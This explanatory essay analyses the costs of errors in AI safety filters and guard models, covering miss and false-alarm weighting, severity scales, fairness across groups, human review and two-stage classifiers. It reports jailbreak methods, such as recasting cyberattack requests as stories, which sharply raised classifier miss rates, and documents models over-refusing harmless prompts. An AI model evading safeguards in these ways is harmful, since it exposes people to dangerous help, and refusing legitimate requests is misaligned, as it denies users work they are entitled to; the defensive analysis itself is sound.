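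Near the boundary, at a w of 0.204, OLMo's weighted error is only about 2% higher than that of the best option. With roughly 700 harmless and 700 harmful items, sampling error could easily make OLMo the best option over a narrow range of w. The result is much firmer at low values of w, where the recommendation to use OLMo for rare harm is supposed to apply. At a w of 0.1, OLMo's weighted error is about 50% higher than that of doing nothing.

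More generally, a filter beats flagging nothing only when w is greater than FA/(1 − Miss), so a low false-alarm rate isn't enough if the filter also catches little. ShieldGemma 9B is the guard model with the fewest false alarms in Hu's tests but also the most misses. It beats flagging nothing only when w is above 0.076, compared with 0.073 for Llama Guard 3. ShieldGemma is therefore never the best choice either, at least on these items. Either guard would be useful at a lower prevalence of harmful requests than any of the six general-purpose models, so an operator who finds that flagging nothing works best may just need a better filter.

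### A weighting from Google DeepMind

Developers can choose a value of w without stating a cost ratio. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that filter requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity as it processes a prompt, so it needs far less compute than a second language model. The researchers set each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted sum of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false alarms for ordinary harmless prompts and 5 on misses.

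These weights apply to rates, and there are far more harmless requests than attacks. The weighting corresponds to a w of 0.1, which puts ten times as much weight on the false alarm rate as on the miss rate. If 1 request in 1,000 is an attack, one miss counts about 100 times as much as one false alarm, and if 1 in 10,000 is, about 1,000 times as much. The researchers gave the rarity of attacks as one reason for the weights, which makes sense, but anyone who reads the weights as a statement about harm would wrongly conclude that the researchers consider a false alarm ten times as bad as a miss.

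At that w, none of the six general-purpose models in Safety-Flag does better than flagging nothing. But the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged only 0.7% of ordinary harmless prompts and missed 8.6% of plainly worded attacks, so its weighted error is 0.016, compared with 0.1 for flagging nothing.

### How much depends on the test items

Part of that difference comes from the prompts, because Safety-Flag includes many harmless items that resemble harmful ones, such as the safe questions in XSTest, and ordinary traffic has far fewer of these. Kramár and colleagues' probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary harmless prompts but 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as a filter, flagged 0.3% and 14.1%. Suppose Qwen2.5-32B's false-alarm rate fell from 18.6% to 1% on ordinary traffic and its miss rate stayed the same. At 1% prevalence, it would then beat flagging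 nothing if a miss was at least slightly worse than a false alarm, whereas at the 18.6% rate a miss has to be 20 times as bad. The "flag nothing" range in the table is therefore probably too wide for a general chatbot, though it may be about right for a service whose users mostly ask about security.

The averages also hide cases where OLMo does well. On three of the seven test sets (XSTest, WildGuard and ToxiGen), it is the best choice for some values of w. On XSTest, it flagged 9% of safe prompts and missed 16% of unsafe ones, so it is the best choice when w is between about 0.11 and 0.75. Its poor average is due in large part to BeaverTails, where it missed 94% of harmful items. These ranges are rough because each test set has only about 100 items of each kind. Still, an operator who needs to filter one type of content should use the rates for that type.

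The comparison also uses one fixed threshold for each model, but an operator with access to the scores can change it. If a model's scores are calibrated on a half-harmful test set, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that an item is harmful. In traffic where 1% of requests are harmful, the same score means odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. The threshold that minimises weighted error on the original scores is 1/(1 + w), which is 0.91 when w is 0.1. A higher threshold might make OLMo or Qwen worth using where flagging nothing is the best option in the table.

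The operator would first need to correct the scores. Hu found that all six models were overconfident, and reduced their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 with temperature scaling, which divides a model's log-odds by a constant. But a constant fitted to half-harmful data corrects the scores only for that mix, so the operator still has to adjust them for real traffic, where harmful requests are rare.

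Using a single λ is another simplification, because it treats every miss as equally bad, while Safety-Flag's harmful items range from insulting remarks to dangerous advice. Since w depends on the product of λ and the odds of harm, an operator could calculate w for each category. If insults make up 1% of requests and a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, w is about 0.1. It is also about 0.1 for a kind of request that is 1,000 times rarer and 1,000 times worse to miss, so rarity alone is no reason to be lenient about the worst requests.

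Finally, the miss rates hold only if people don't try to get around the filter. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite cyberattack requests as part of a story, and used another automatic check to confirm that the answers were still harmful. Their probe's miss rate rose from 8.6% to 42.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 8.6% to 20.7%. The probe missed only 2.4% of requests that used publicly known jailbreaks, perhaps because those jailbreaks are easy to recognise.

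At 1% prevalence, Qwen2.5-32B currently beats both flagging nothing and flagging everything when a miss is between 20 and about 930 times as bad as a false alarm. If rewriting raised its miss rate to 42.5% as well, that range would shrink to between 32 and 190. An operator with a λ of 500 would then do better to flag everything than to use the filter.

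## Do all misses and all wrong refusals count the same?

Using one cost ratio for every miss can lead an operator to choose the more harmful of two filters. Suppose Systems C and D each screen 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and each raises 100 false alarms. The operator has decided how many false alarms a miss is worth at three levels of severity:

| Severity | Harmful requests | Cost of one miss, in false alarms | Misses by System C | Misses by System D |
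|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 70 | 2 | 8 | 30 |
| Moderate | 25 | 20 | 4 | 5 |
| Severe | 5 | 1,000 | 3 | 1 |
| All levels | 100 | | 15 | 36 |
| Total cost of misses | | | 3,096 | 1,160 |

C misses fewer than half as many harmful requests as D, but its misses do about 2.7 times as much harm. Giving every miss the same average weight would make C look better. Given how common each level is, missing the average harmful request is 56.4 times as bad as a false alarm, so C's misses would count as much as 846 false alarms and D's as much as 2,030. The average is only reliable for systems that miss about the same share of requests at every level. The exact weight of a severe miss matters much less, because with the other two levels weighted as in the table, D is better whenever a severe miss is worse than 32 false alarms.

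### A cost for each level

The general formula replaces the single λ with one for each level of severity s:

cost per request = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + Σ π_s × λ_s × miss rate_s

Here π_s is the share of all requests that are harmful at level s, and the sum runs over the levels.

Weighting harms by severity also changes the rule for when to block. If a request has probability p_s of being harmful at level s and p_0 of being harmless, blocking has the lower expected loss when Σ λ_s p_s is greater than p_0. The filter should allow a request with a 30% chance of being mildly harmful and a 70% chance of being harmless, because the expected loss is 0.6 if it is allowed and 0.7 if it is blocked. It should block a request with only a 1% chance of being severely harmful, because the expected loss is 10 if it is allowed and 0.99 if it is blocked. A filter that gives only an overall probability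 of harm would score the first request 30 times higher than the second, and no single threshold on that score would handle both correctly.

False alarms also vary in how much harm they do. Refusing to say where to buy a can of coke is a nuisance, while the refusals Hugging Face met after its break-in hindered critical defensive work. An operator can add a second sum to the formula, with a weight for each kind of false alarm. These kinds could be based on the four categories Anthropic already uses to sort cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. ("Dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders.) Blocking someone debugging code is plainly a false alarm, but it's harder to classify a block on someone scanning public servers, which is low-risk dual use. Anthropic deliberately blocks many such requests as a precaution.

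### Guard models trained on severity

To weight errors by severity, an operator needs to know each item's severity level. *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) provides severity scales for answers on 11 topics, such as weapons, self-harm and privacy, ranging from level 0 (safe) to level 4 (the worst). Seven features determine the level, including whether the answer discusses, instructs or encourages, and whether it could hurt one person or a whole group. For invasion of privacy, a general discussion is level 1, general instructions are level 2, detailed instructions are level 3 and instructions that someone could act on directly are level 4.

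Public chatbots rarely give harmful answers on demand, let alone at a chosen level. The researchers therefore had models rewrite harmful answers at each of the four levels, and human annotators kept the ones that fitted. They used part of this collection to train four sets of answer generators, one for each level, and part of it to build a test of 988 answers. The table shows the share of harmful answers that several guards caught:

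| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 8.5% | 39.7% | 73.4% | 65.6% | 52.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 10.2% | 46.4% | 77.3% | 75.3% | 58.6% |
| WildGuard | 6.5% | 50.0% | 86.0% | 83.4% | 65.2% |
| ShieldGemma | 14.7% | 69.9% | 93.6% | 94.3% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o | 21.1% | 68.5% | 93.4% | 93.3% | 76.5% |
| BingoGuard | 19.3% | 75.2% | 95.2% | 96.7% | 79.4% |

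The very low figures for level 1 partly reflect a disagreement about what counts as harmful. Many safety policies allow general discussion of dangerous topics, and the researchers left level 1 out when they trained their own guard to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. The figures for level 4 are more worrying because Llama Guard 2 missed about a third of the worst answers, a larger share than at level 3.

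GPT-4o and ShieldGemma are a real but much milder case of Systems C and D. GPT-4o caught slightly more overall, though the rates at each level suggest the two were closer to a tie. ShieldGemma caught more at every level above 1, so GPT-4o's advantage came entirely from level 1. On a test with equal numbers of answers at each level, GPT-4o would miss fewer answers, but ShieldGemma's misses would do less total harm if each level is more than about 1.6 times as bad as the one below. The gap at level 4 is only one percentage point, or a few answers on a test of this size, so a new sample could easily reverse it.

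A guard's ordinary score mostly doesn't rise with severity, so a high threshold can't be relied on to let mild material through and still stop the worst. Llama Guard 3 gave unsafe answers an average probability of over 0.9 of being unsafe at every severity level. Yin and colleagues also compared the order of the scores with the order of severity for 279 requests that had answers at several levels. The two orders disagreed for 56 requests with Llama Guard 3 and for 80 with BingoGuard itself.

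BingoGuard can also output a severity level separately, and it does this fairly well. Its F1 averaged 78% across the levels, compared with 54% for GPT-4o when given five examples. The task isn't easy for people either. When six annotators graded 200 answers, their agreement was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

A system is better than its overall miss rate suggests if it catches a larger share of the worst material than of the rest. The self-assessment method that Zhang and colleagues tested on Claude Fable 5 misses 22% of potentially harmful conversations overall, but only 6% of the high-priority ones. Both figures are relative to a stronger classifier, so they leave out any harm that the classifier also missed.

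### Scoring how usable an answer is

A rubric (a marking scheme for one question) can grade an answer more finely than four levels. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited red teamers to extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics from a guarded Claude model, and used rubrics to grade what they extracted. To make the rubrics, they had a version of the model without safety training answer each question, then listed the key facts in its answers. A grading model gave a red teamer's answer a point for each fact it contained. In the paper's illustration, an answer in French scores 6 out of 12.

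The number of misses this method finds depends on how detailed an answer must be to count as a miss. The red teamers submitted 113 reports. Nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail of the unrestricted model. None answered more than five with as much detail as that model, and none answered all ten at either standard.

Rubrics can also overstate harm. Red teamers learned to score points by getting the model to write very long answers, and Sharma and colleagues believe many high-scoring answers were much less useful than the unrestricted ones. The rubrics did not reliably separate harmless background knowledge from information that someone could act on. Adding up points also gives every fact equal weight, although an answer that leaves out one essential step may be useless.

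The harm from several misses may also be more or less than the total of their separate harms. The most successful red teamer got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If making a weapon took ten steps, and an attacker had an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6 to the power of 10, or about 0.6%. Real steps aren't independent, and an attacker can look elsewhere for whatever is missing. But the example shows why a technique that works on every question is far more dangerous than one that works on some, even if the second produces many misses. The cost formula adds up misses one at a time, so it doesn't account for this difference.

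### Rating a jailbreak instead of an answer

In June 2026, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The jailbreak significantly speeds up the work of experts |
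| Breadth | It works for a narrow target | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

A fuller draft covers only cybersecurity. It adds the four scores to give a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets a 0. Graders can't lower the final level, but they can raise it if they think the rubric underestimates the danger, for example because nobody can fix the problem soon.

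Adding the scores makes sense if each extra point multiplies the risk, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the underlying quantities. Anthropic describes the scale as logarithmic "in spirit". The special rule for capability gain fits this reading, since anything multiplied by zero is zero.

BingoGuard grades severity by what an answer contains, while the jailbreak scale grades it by what an attacker gains compared with the tools already available. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw at that time would have been serious. The same jailbreak with the same output would get a 0 today, because every security scanner detects the flaw. The severity of a miss can therefore change over time, and severity labels in a fixed test set will go out of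 date.

Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls. Anthropic then found that every other model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration, and it classed the jailbreak as minor. A scale based only on content would probably have rated working exploit code as severe.

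An operator shouldn't use the jailbreak level directly as λ. Capability gain affects how bad a miss is, but discoverability and ease of weaponisation mainly affect how often attackers will succeed, which the miss rate and the share of harmful requests already measure. Using the level as λ would count discoverability and ease of weaponisation twice.

Developers may also have an incentive to rate their own failures as minor. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, most labs exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, which leaves outsiders few chances to challenge a developer's rating. Anthropic's programme is more open, since anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, but it covers only cybersecurity. An industry-wide scale might help. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed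 one modelled on the system security teams use to rate software flaws. It covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026).

### Errors by social group

Even errors of equal severity can fall mostly on a few people. Al Hasan and Biswas examined this in their 21-model audit using ToxiGen, a set of about 250,000 machine-written statements about 13 social groups, roughly half of them toxic. The differences between groups were clearest in wrong refusals. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of all harmless prompts, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latino people. Llama-3-8B, an earlier version, refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory.

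The gap for Jewish people is too large to be chance, since the test contains nearly 20,000 prompts about them. It might still have causes other than the group's name. Machine-written statements about different groups differ in content, and the harmless ones about Jewish people may resemble hate speech more closely. A stricter test would change only the group named in each sentence.

The audit's evidence on harmful compliance is much weaker than its abstract suggests. The abstract describes "substantially weaker protection against disability-targeted attacks", and the best support is Airavata, which gave harmful responses to 9.0% of toxic prompts about mental disability, compared with 4.2% of toxic prompts overall. But Airavata is the only model in the results table that clearly did worst on disability, and even its rate for physical disability was slightly below its average. DeepSeek-R1-7B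 did better on mental disability than on any other group, and four models, including Jais and Silma, did worst on prompts about women.

Most of the other gaps in harmful compliance are tiny. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to 0.20% of toxic prompts about women and 0.04% of those about Muslims, a fivefold difference that amounts to about 19 responses against 4. The choice of judge model matters more. Llama-3.1-8B's overall rate was 0.11% with the first judge and 1.12% with the second.

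The audit also adjusts refusal rates for how toxic each group's prompts were, which removes gaps caused by differences in toxicity. For example, a model that refused 80% of toxic prompts and 10% of harmless ones about every group would refuse 52% of the prompts about a group if 60% of them were toxic, but 45% if half were.

The adjustment changes very little. The largest correction in the results table is 1.16 percentage points, for prompts about physical disability in Llama-3-8B. (The audit's text gives a correction of 2.16 points for Teuken, but the table shows none above 0.88 for that model.) The table's caption describes positive corrections as "over-protection", but by the audit's own definition, the correction measures how far the mix of prompts distorts a group's refusal rate, not how the model treats the group. The figures fit that definition, because the models that refuse a lot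 mostly have corrections in the same direction for the same groups. In any case, the rates for Jewish and Latino people come from harmless prompts only, so the mix of toxic and harmless prompts can't explain them.

Refusing more prompts about a group doesn't necessarily protect it. Llama-3.1-8B refused many harmless prompts about Jewish people and also had its second-highest rate of harmful compliance on toxic prompts about them, though that rate was very low (0.19%).

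### Dialect and language

The audit sorts prompts by the people they are about, but a filter can also make more errors on text written by a particular group. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Part of the problem was the training labels. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its likely dialect.

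If the labels in a test set contain the same bias as the training data, a filter that blocks harmless tweets in the dialect will be scored as catching harm.

The audit doesn't separate prompts by dialect, so it can't show whether newer models have this problem. It also uses only English prompts, and Al Hasan and Biswas warn that models such as Qwen and DeepSeek may behave differently in the languages their developers work in. Nearly every guard in *TRACE* got higher F1 scores on Chinese prompts, but those scores don't show whether English speakers got less protection or more wrong refusals.

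### Professional fields

Technical vocabulary causes similar trouble. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in the value that a lender assigns to an asset, to allow for risk. Someone who asks for ways to hide large haircuts wants help with deception, but a guard may classify the request as harmless if its training didn't cover the term. For *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,646 such terms from finance, health care and law, used GPT-4o to write harmful prompts around them, and made harmless prompts from Wikipedia articles. Domain experts annotated the 2,275 items in the test set. The researchers trained a guard on similar material, and it beat WildGuard by up to 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on answers.

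Part of that lead may come from how the researchers made the data. Since the harmful and harmless prompts have different origins, they may differ in style, and a guard trained on the same kind of material could learn to recognise the style. Some of the labels are also debatable. One of the paper's examples of a harmful prompt is a request for a way to make a risk-free profit by betting on both sides of an event with different bookmakers. Choi and colleagues note that this isn't always illegal, although many betting platforms forbid it. Letting this request through would count as a miss by their standard, but many operators would disagree.

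Specialists also get more false alarms, because their ordinary questions resemble dangerous ones. Kramár and colleagues' probe for cyberattacks flagged harmless questions about cybersecurity nearly ten times as often as ordinary harmless prompts. Sharma and colleagues' chemical-weapons classifiers increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude conversations, but the increase was more noticeable on questions about chemistry.

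A small average increase in wrong refusals can hide a large increase for one profession. If 1% of conversations were about chemistry and all the extra refusals fell on them, an average increase of 0.38 percentage points would mean the classifiers refused an additional 38% of chemistry conversations. The researchers chose thresholds that caught as many jailbreaks as possible while keeping false alarms below fixed limits on WildChat and OR-Bench. Those limits apply to broad collections of prompts, so they don't guarantee a low false alarm rate for chemists.

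Misses also differ by field. The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* separates attempts to get help with chemical weapons from attempts to get help with biological ones. In November 2026, a single attempt had a 5.7% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards for chemical weapons and a 6.2% chance for biological weapons. The difference between developers was larger, with GPT-6.2 Astra at 1.4% for chemical weapons.

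### Why error rates can't all be equal

A filter generally can't equalise every type of error rate across groups at once. This limits the obvious response to these differences, which is to require the same error rates for every group. Suppose a filter misses 10% of harmful posts and blocks 5% of harmless ones in each of two online communities. In the first, 10% of posts are harmful, and in the second, 1% are.

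| | First community | Second community |
|---|---|---|
| Share of posts that are harmful | 10% | 1% |
| Miss rate | 10% | 10% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 5% |
| Precision (share of blocked posts that are harmful) | 67% | 15% |

A blocked post in the second community is much more likely to be harmless, because harmful posts are rarer there. Rearranging Bayes' theorem shows how the error rates and precision constrain one another:

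false-alarm rate = π/(1 − π) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

If two groups have the same precision and miss rate but different prevalence (π), their false-alarm rates have to differ. To reach a precision of 67% in the second community without missing more harmful posts, the filter would need a false-alarm rate of 0.45%, one-eleventh of its rate in the first. The main exception is a filter that never raises a false alarm.

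The conflict became well known through a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated about 45% of Black defendants and about 24% of white defendants as higher risk. The company behind the tool replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used the equation above to show that when groups reoffend at different rates, a tool that meets the company's standard can't also have equal miss and false-alarm rates.

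Each criterion protects different people. Equal false-alarm rates give innocent users in every group the same chance of being blocked. Equal miss rates give the targets of abuse the same protection. Equal precision matters most when a block leads to a further penalty, such as a ban, because an accusation is then as likely to be true in one group as in another.

To minimise the total harm from errors, the best policy is one threshold for everyone, provided the scores are calibrated within each group and each kind of error does the same harm in every group. The group with a smaller share of harmful material will then usually have a lower false-alarm rate and a higher miss rate. Equalising those rates would take a different threshold for each group, so the filter might block a sentence from one person and allow the same sentence from another. Many people would consider that unfair in itself.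 Separate thresholds would also require the operator to know which group each user belongs to.

The argument also assumes that the prevalence of harmful material in each group is known. If annotators wrongly mark harmless posts in one dialect as offensive, its speakers will appear to produce more harmful material than they do, and an operator could use the apparent difference to justify blocking them more often.

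Equal rates aren't always an improvement, either. A developer could close Llama-3.1-8B's gap by making the model refuse more harmless prompts about every other group, which would help nobody. But the mathematical conflict doesn't justify the gap, because it arises only when prevalence differs between groups, and about half of the ToxiGen prompts about each group are toxic. A better model could therefore refuse fewer harmless prompts about Jewish people without making any of the other rates less equal.

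## What changes when a system can do more than answer or block?

A filter that isn't worth using when it blocks everything it flags can become worthwhile if a person checks the flags first. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. At the error rates Hu measured, Qwen2.5-32B would raise about 1,841 false alarms and miss about 9 harmful requests. Together these errors are as bad as 2,015 false alarms, slightly worse than the 2,000 for having no filter. If reviewers check all 1,933 flagged requests and always decide correctly, and each check is a fifth as bad as a false alarm, the total falls to about 560.

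Human review is one of four common alternatives to a plain refusal. Each changes what an error costs:

| What happens to a flagged request | Cost if it is harmless | Cost if it is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A full false alarm | None |
| Human review | A delay and the reviewer's time | The reviewer's time, plus a full miss if the reviewer clears it |
| Second, costlier classifier | Some computing, plus a full false alarm if the second classifier also flags it | Some computing, plus a full miss if the second classifier clears it |
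| Fallback to a less capable model | A worse answer | Whatever help the weaker model gives |
| Partial answer | The missing detail | Whatever help the remaining detail gives |

Human review works better for social media posts, which can often wait an hour, than for chatbots, whose users expect an answer in seconds. In the example, reviewers would also have to read almost a fifth of all requests, which would be expensive and intrusive.

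### The rule with two thresholds

Let a false alarm cost 1, a miss λ and a review d, and assume for now that reviewers are always right. If a request has probability p of being harmful, allowing it costs λp on average, blocking it costs 1 − p, and reviewing it costs d. Review is cheaper than allowing when p is above d/λ, and cheaper than blocking when p is below 1 − d. The operator should therefore review a request when:

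d/λ < p < 1 − d

With λ = 20 and d = 0.2, review is the best option for any request with a probability of harm between 1% and 80%. A request with a 30% chance of being harmful has an expected loss of 6 if the operator allows it, 0.7 if the operator blocks it and 0.2 if someone reviews it. Without review, the operator would block everything above 1/21, or about 5%. Review therefore replaces most of the blocking, and also covers requests between 1% and 5% that the operator would otherwise allow.

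If the penalty d for sending a case to review is too high, the two thresholds meet and the system sends no cases to review. This happens when d reaches λ/(1 + λ), which is about 0.95 for λ = 20 and 0.5 when the two errors are equally bad (λ = 1).

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a system that can decline to classify an item. Chow's rule treats both errors as equally bad, so with d = 0.2 the system declines between 0.2 and 0.8. Bao-Gang Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, gives the version for unequal errors and the limit on d. (This is not the Hu who created Safety-Flag.)

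Pauker and Kassirer derived a similar rule for medical tests in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*. A doctor should withhold treatment below one probability of disease, treat without testing above another, and test only in between. Their thresholds also depend on how reliable the test is, just as the thresholds for review depend on how reliable the reviewers are. If reviewers clear 10% of the harmful requests they see and block 5% of the harmless ones, then with λ = 20 and d = 0.2, the range of harm probabilities that justifies review shrinks from between 0.01 and 0.8 to between about 0.014 and 0.25. Above that range, blocking at once is better because the risk that a reviewer clears a harmful request outweighs the benefit of allowing a harmless one.

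### Why the probabilities have to be calibrated

The rule compares p with fixed numbers, so it works only if the scores are true probabilities. Suppose a guard gives each request in a group a score of 0.005, but 5% of them are harmful. The rule lets them all through, with an average loss of 1 per request, when reviewing them would have kept the loss to 0.2. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors.

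The scores only have to be accurate near the thresholds. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, if the upper threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether an item's probability is 0.88 or 0.96. But the lower threshold here is 1%, and checking a score that low takes hundreds of labelled examples, only a few of which will be harmful.

Temperature scaling, the correction described earlier, cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 for Safety-Flag's six overconfident general-purpose models. Calibration error is roughly the average gap between a model's confidence in its choices and how often they are right. Hu fitted a constant, called the temperature, for each model on half of the items and tested it on the other half. The temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama. At 9.0, 99% confidence becomes about 62%.

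| Model | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | Error rate on all items | Error rate on the most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.5% | 3.8% | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16.9% | 3.7% | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.4% | 5.1% | 20.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 19.8% | 3.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 12.5% | 4.8% | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8% | 11.8% | 46.4% | 33.2% |

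Temperature scaling didn't change any of the models' decisions, because dividing log-odds by a positive number can't move a score across 0.5. But it can move a score across 0.01 or 0.8, so it changes which items go to review under the two-threshold rule.

The operator also has to adjust the scores because harmful requests are rare in real traffic. If 1% of requests are harmful, a score of 0.5 on a test set where half the requests are harmful corresponds to a true probability of 0.01, and a score of about 0.997 corresponds to a true probability of 0.8. With λ = 20 and d = 0.2, an operator should therefore review nearly everything the model flags and block almost nothing automatically, as in the example with 10,000 requests.

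An operator can also set the two thresholds without calibrated scores. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) derives them from the ROC curve, on the grounds that exact probabilities are impossible to obtain in practice. This method still requires labelled data that resemble real traffic.

### Choosing what to review

The last two columns of the table show the results of sending to review the half of the items on which the model is least confident. Sending a random half would leave the error rate on the remaining items unchanged, so any fall occurs because the model is less confident on the items it gets wrong.

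The half sent to review would contain 84% of Qwen2.5-32B's errors but only 62% of OLMo's, not much better than the 50% expected in a random half. The gap is wider if reviewers only have time for the least confident fifth, which contains 57% of Qwen2.5-32B's errors and 28% of OLMo's.

These two models had the same calibration error before scaling, so good calibration doesn't guarantee that review will find the mistakes. OLMo's calibration error was also much higher on harmful items (31%) than on harmless ones (6%), a difference its average doesn't show. This means it was often confident when it missed harm, so reviewing its least confident answers would leave many of those misses uncorrected.

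Hu also asked each model to rate its confidence from 1 to 10. The ratings were better calibrated than the probabilities of the answer letters but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. They are still useful when a provider doesn't reveal the probabilities.

Reviewing the half of decisions a system is least confident about gives doubtful flags and doubtful passes equal priority. If misses are much worse than false alarms, reviewers should spend more time on doubtful passes, as the two-threshold rule implies.

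### Learning when to escalate

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a small second model to predict when a language model's moderation decision is wrong. The second model uses the probabilities of the possible answers, the language model's stated confidence, and two extra answers the language model can give, one for missing evidence and one for cases the policy doesn't clearly cover. The extra answers help with routing, since a senior reviewer can deal with missing evidence, while a gap in the policy means the policy needs to change.

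In a text test where gpt-4o-mini made 150 wrong decisions, the predictor sent 148 items to review, while the best simple measure of uncertainty sent 331. Bachar and colleagues report that the cost fell from $132 to $38, but they count the benefit of each caught error twice by leaving out the error's cost and then subtracting it as well. Adding up only the costs of reviews and uncaught errors gives roughly $120 for the predictor and over $200 for the simple measure, compared with $127 for trusting every decision.

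The predictor is therefore much better at choosing what to review, but review itself helped very little in this test, as the two-threshold rule would suggest. The researchers counted a review as about 64% as bad as an error, and both kinds of error as equally bad. Above 50%, reversing a doubtful yes-or-no decision is better than having someone check it. Review would look much better if a miss were many times worse than a review, as it may be for dangerous requests.

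On a harder set of videos in 12 languages, the predictor did no better than the simple measures for three of the nine models. Bachar and colleagues' formula also uses fixed costs, though they acknowledge that real costs depend on severity and on the reviewer's expertise.

### Screening in two stages

A second classifier can replace the reviewer. The first classifier uses little compute and checks every request, while the second is more accurate and checks only the requests the first one flags. If the system blocks a request only when both flag it, it produces fewer false alarms but misses more harmful requests than the first classifier would alone.

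Suppose a system blocks a request only when two classifiers both flag it. The first flags 98% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, and the second flags 95% and 1%. If their errors are independent, the system blocks only 0.1% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for the second classifier alone. But it blocks 0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1% of harmful requests, so the miss rate rises from 5% to 6.9%. Blocking when either classifier flags a request would miss fewer harmful requests but block more harmless ones.

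Missed targets add up over many stages. *Optimal Reserve Price for Online Ads Trading Based on Inventory Identification* (2017) gives the example of ten stages that each catch 95% of the target items and wrongly flag 52% of the others. Together they wrongly flag 0.14% of the others but catch only 60% of the targets.

Real classifiers' errors aren't independent, because two classifiers will often misclassify the same request. If the first classifier flagged every harmless request that the second flagged, adding the first wouldn't reduce the second's false alarms.

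*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes how Anthropic developed a two-stage system to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers began with an exchange classifier, which reads an answer together with its prompt. They then put a smaller classifier in front of the exchange classifier, and later replaced the smaller one with a probe, which takes almost no compute to run.

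| System | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) | Share of traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, with separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

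The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier alone. Anthropic says it adds about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude. Screening in stages accounts for only part of the saving. When the researchers added the small classifier, compute use fell by a factor of 5.4, but a newer second-stage classifier and a more efficient pipeline accounted for a factor of 3 on their own.

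In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so more than 99% of escalated exchanges were not flagged. That many false alarms would be unacceptable if each one led to a refusal, but here each one uses only a little computing. The developers can therefore set the first threshold low, and they need to because no later stage checks the exchanges that the probe lets through.

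The final system blocks based on a weighted combination of scores from its two stages, the probe and the classifier, so a very high probe score can lead to a block even when the classifier's score is somewhat low. Combining the scores also helps because the two stages' errors are more independent than those of two ordinary classifiers.

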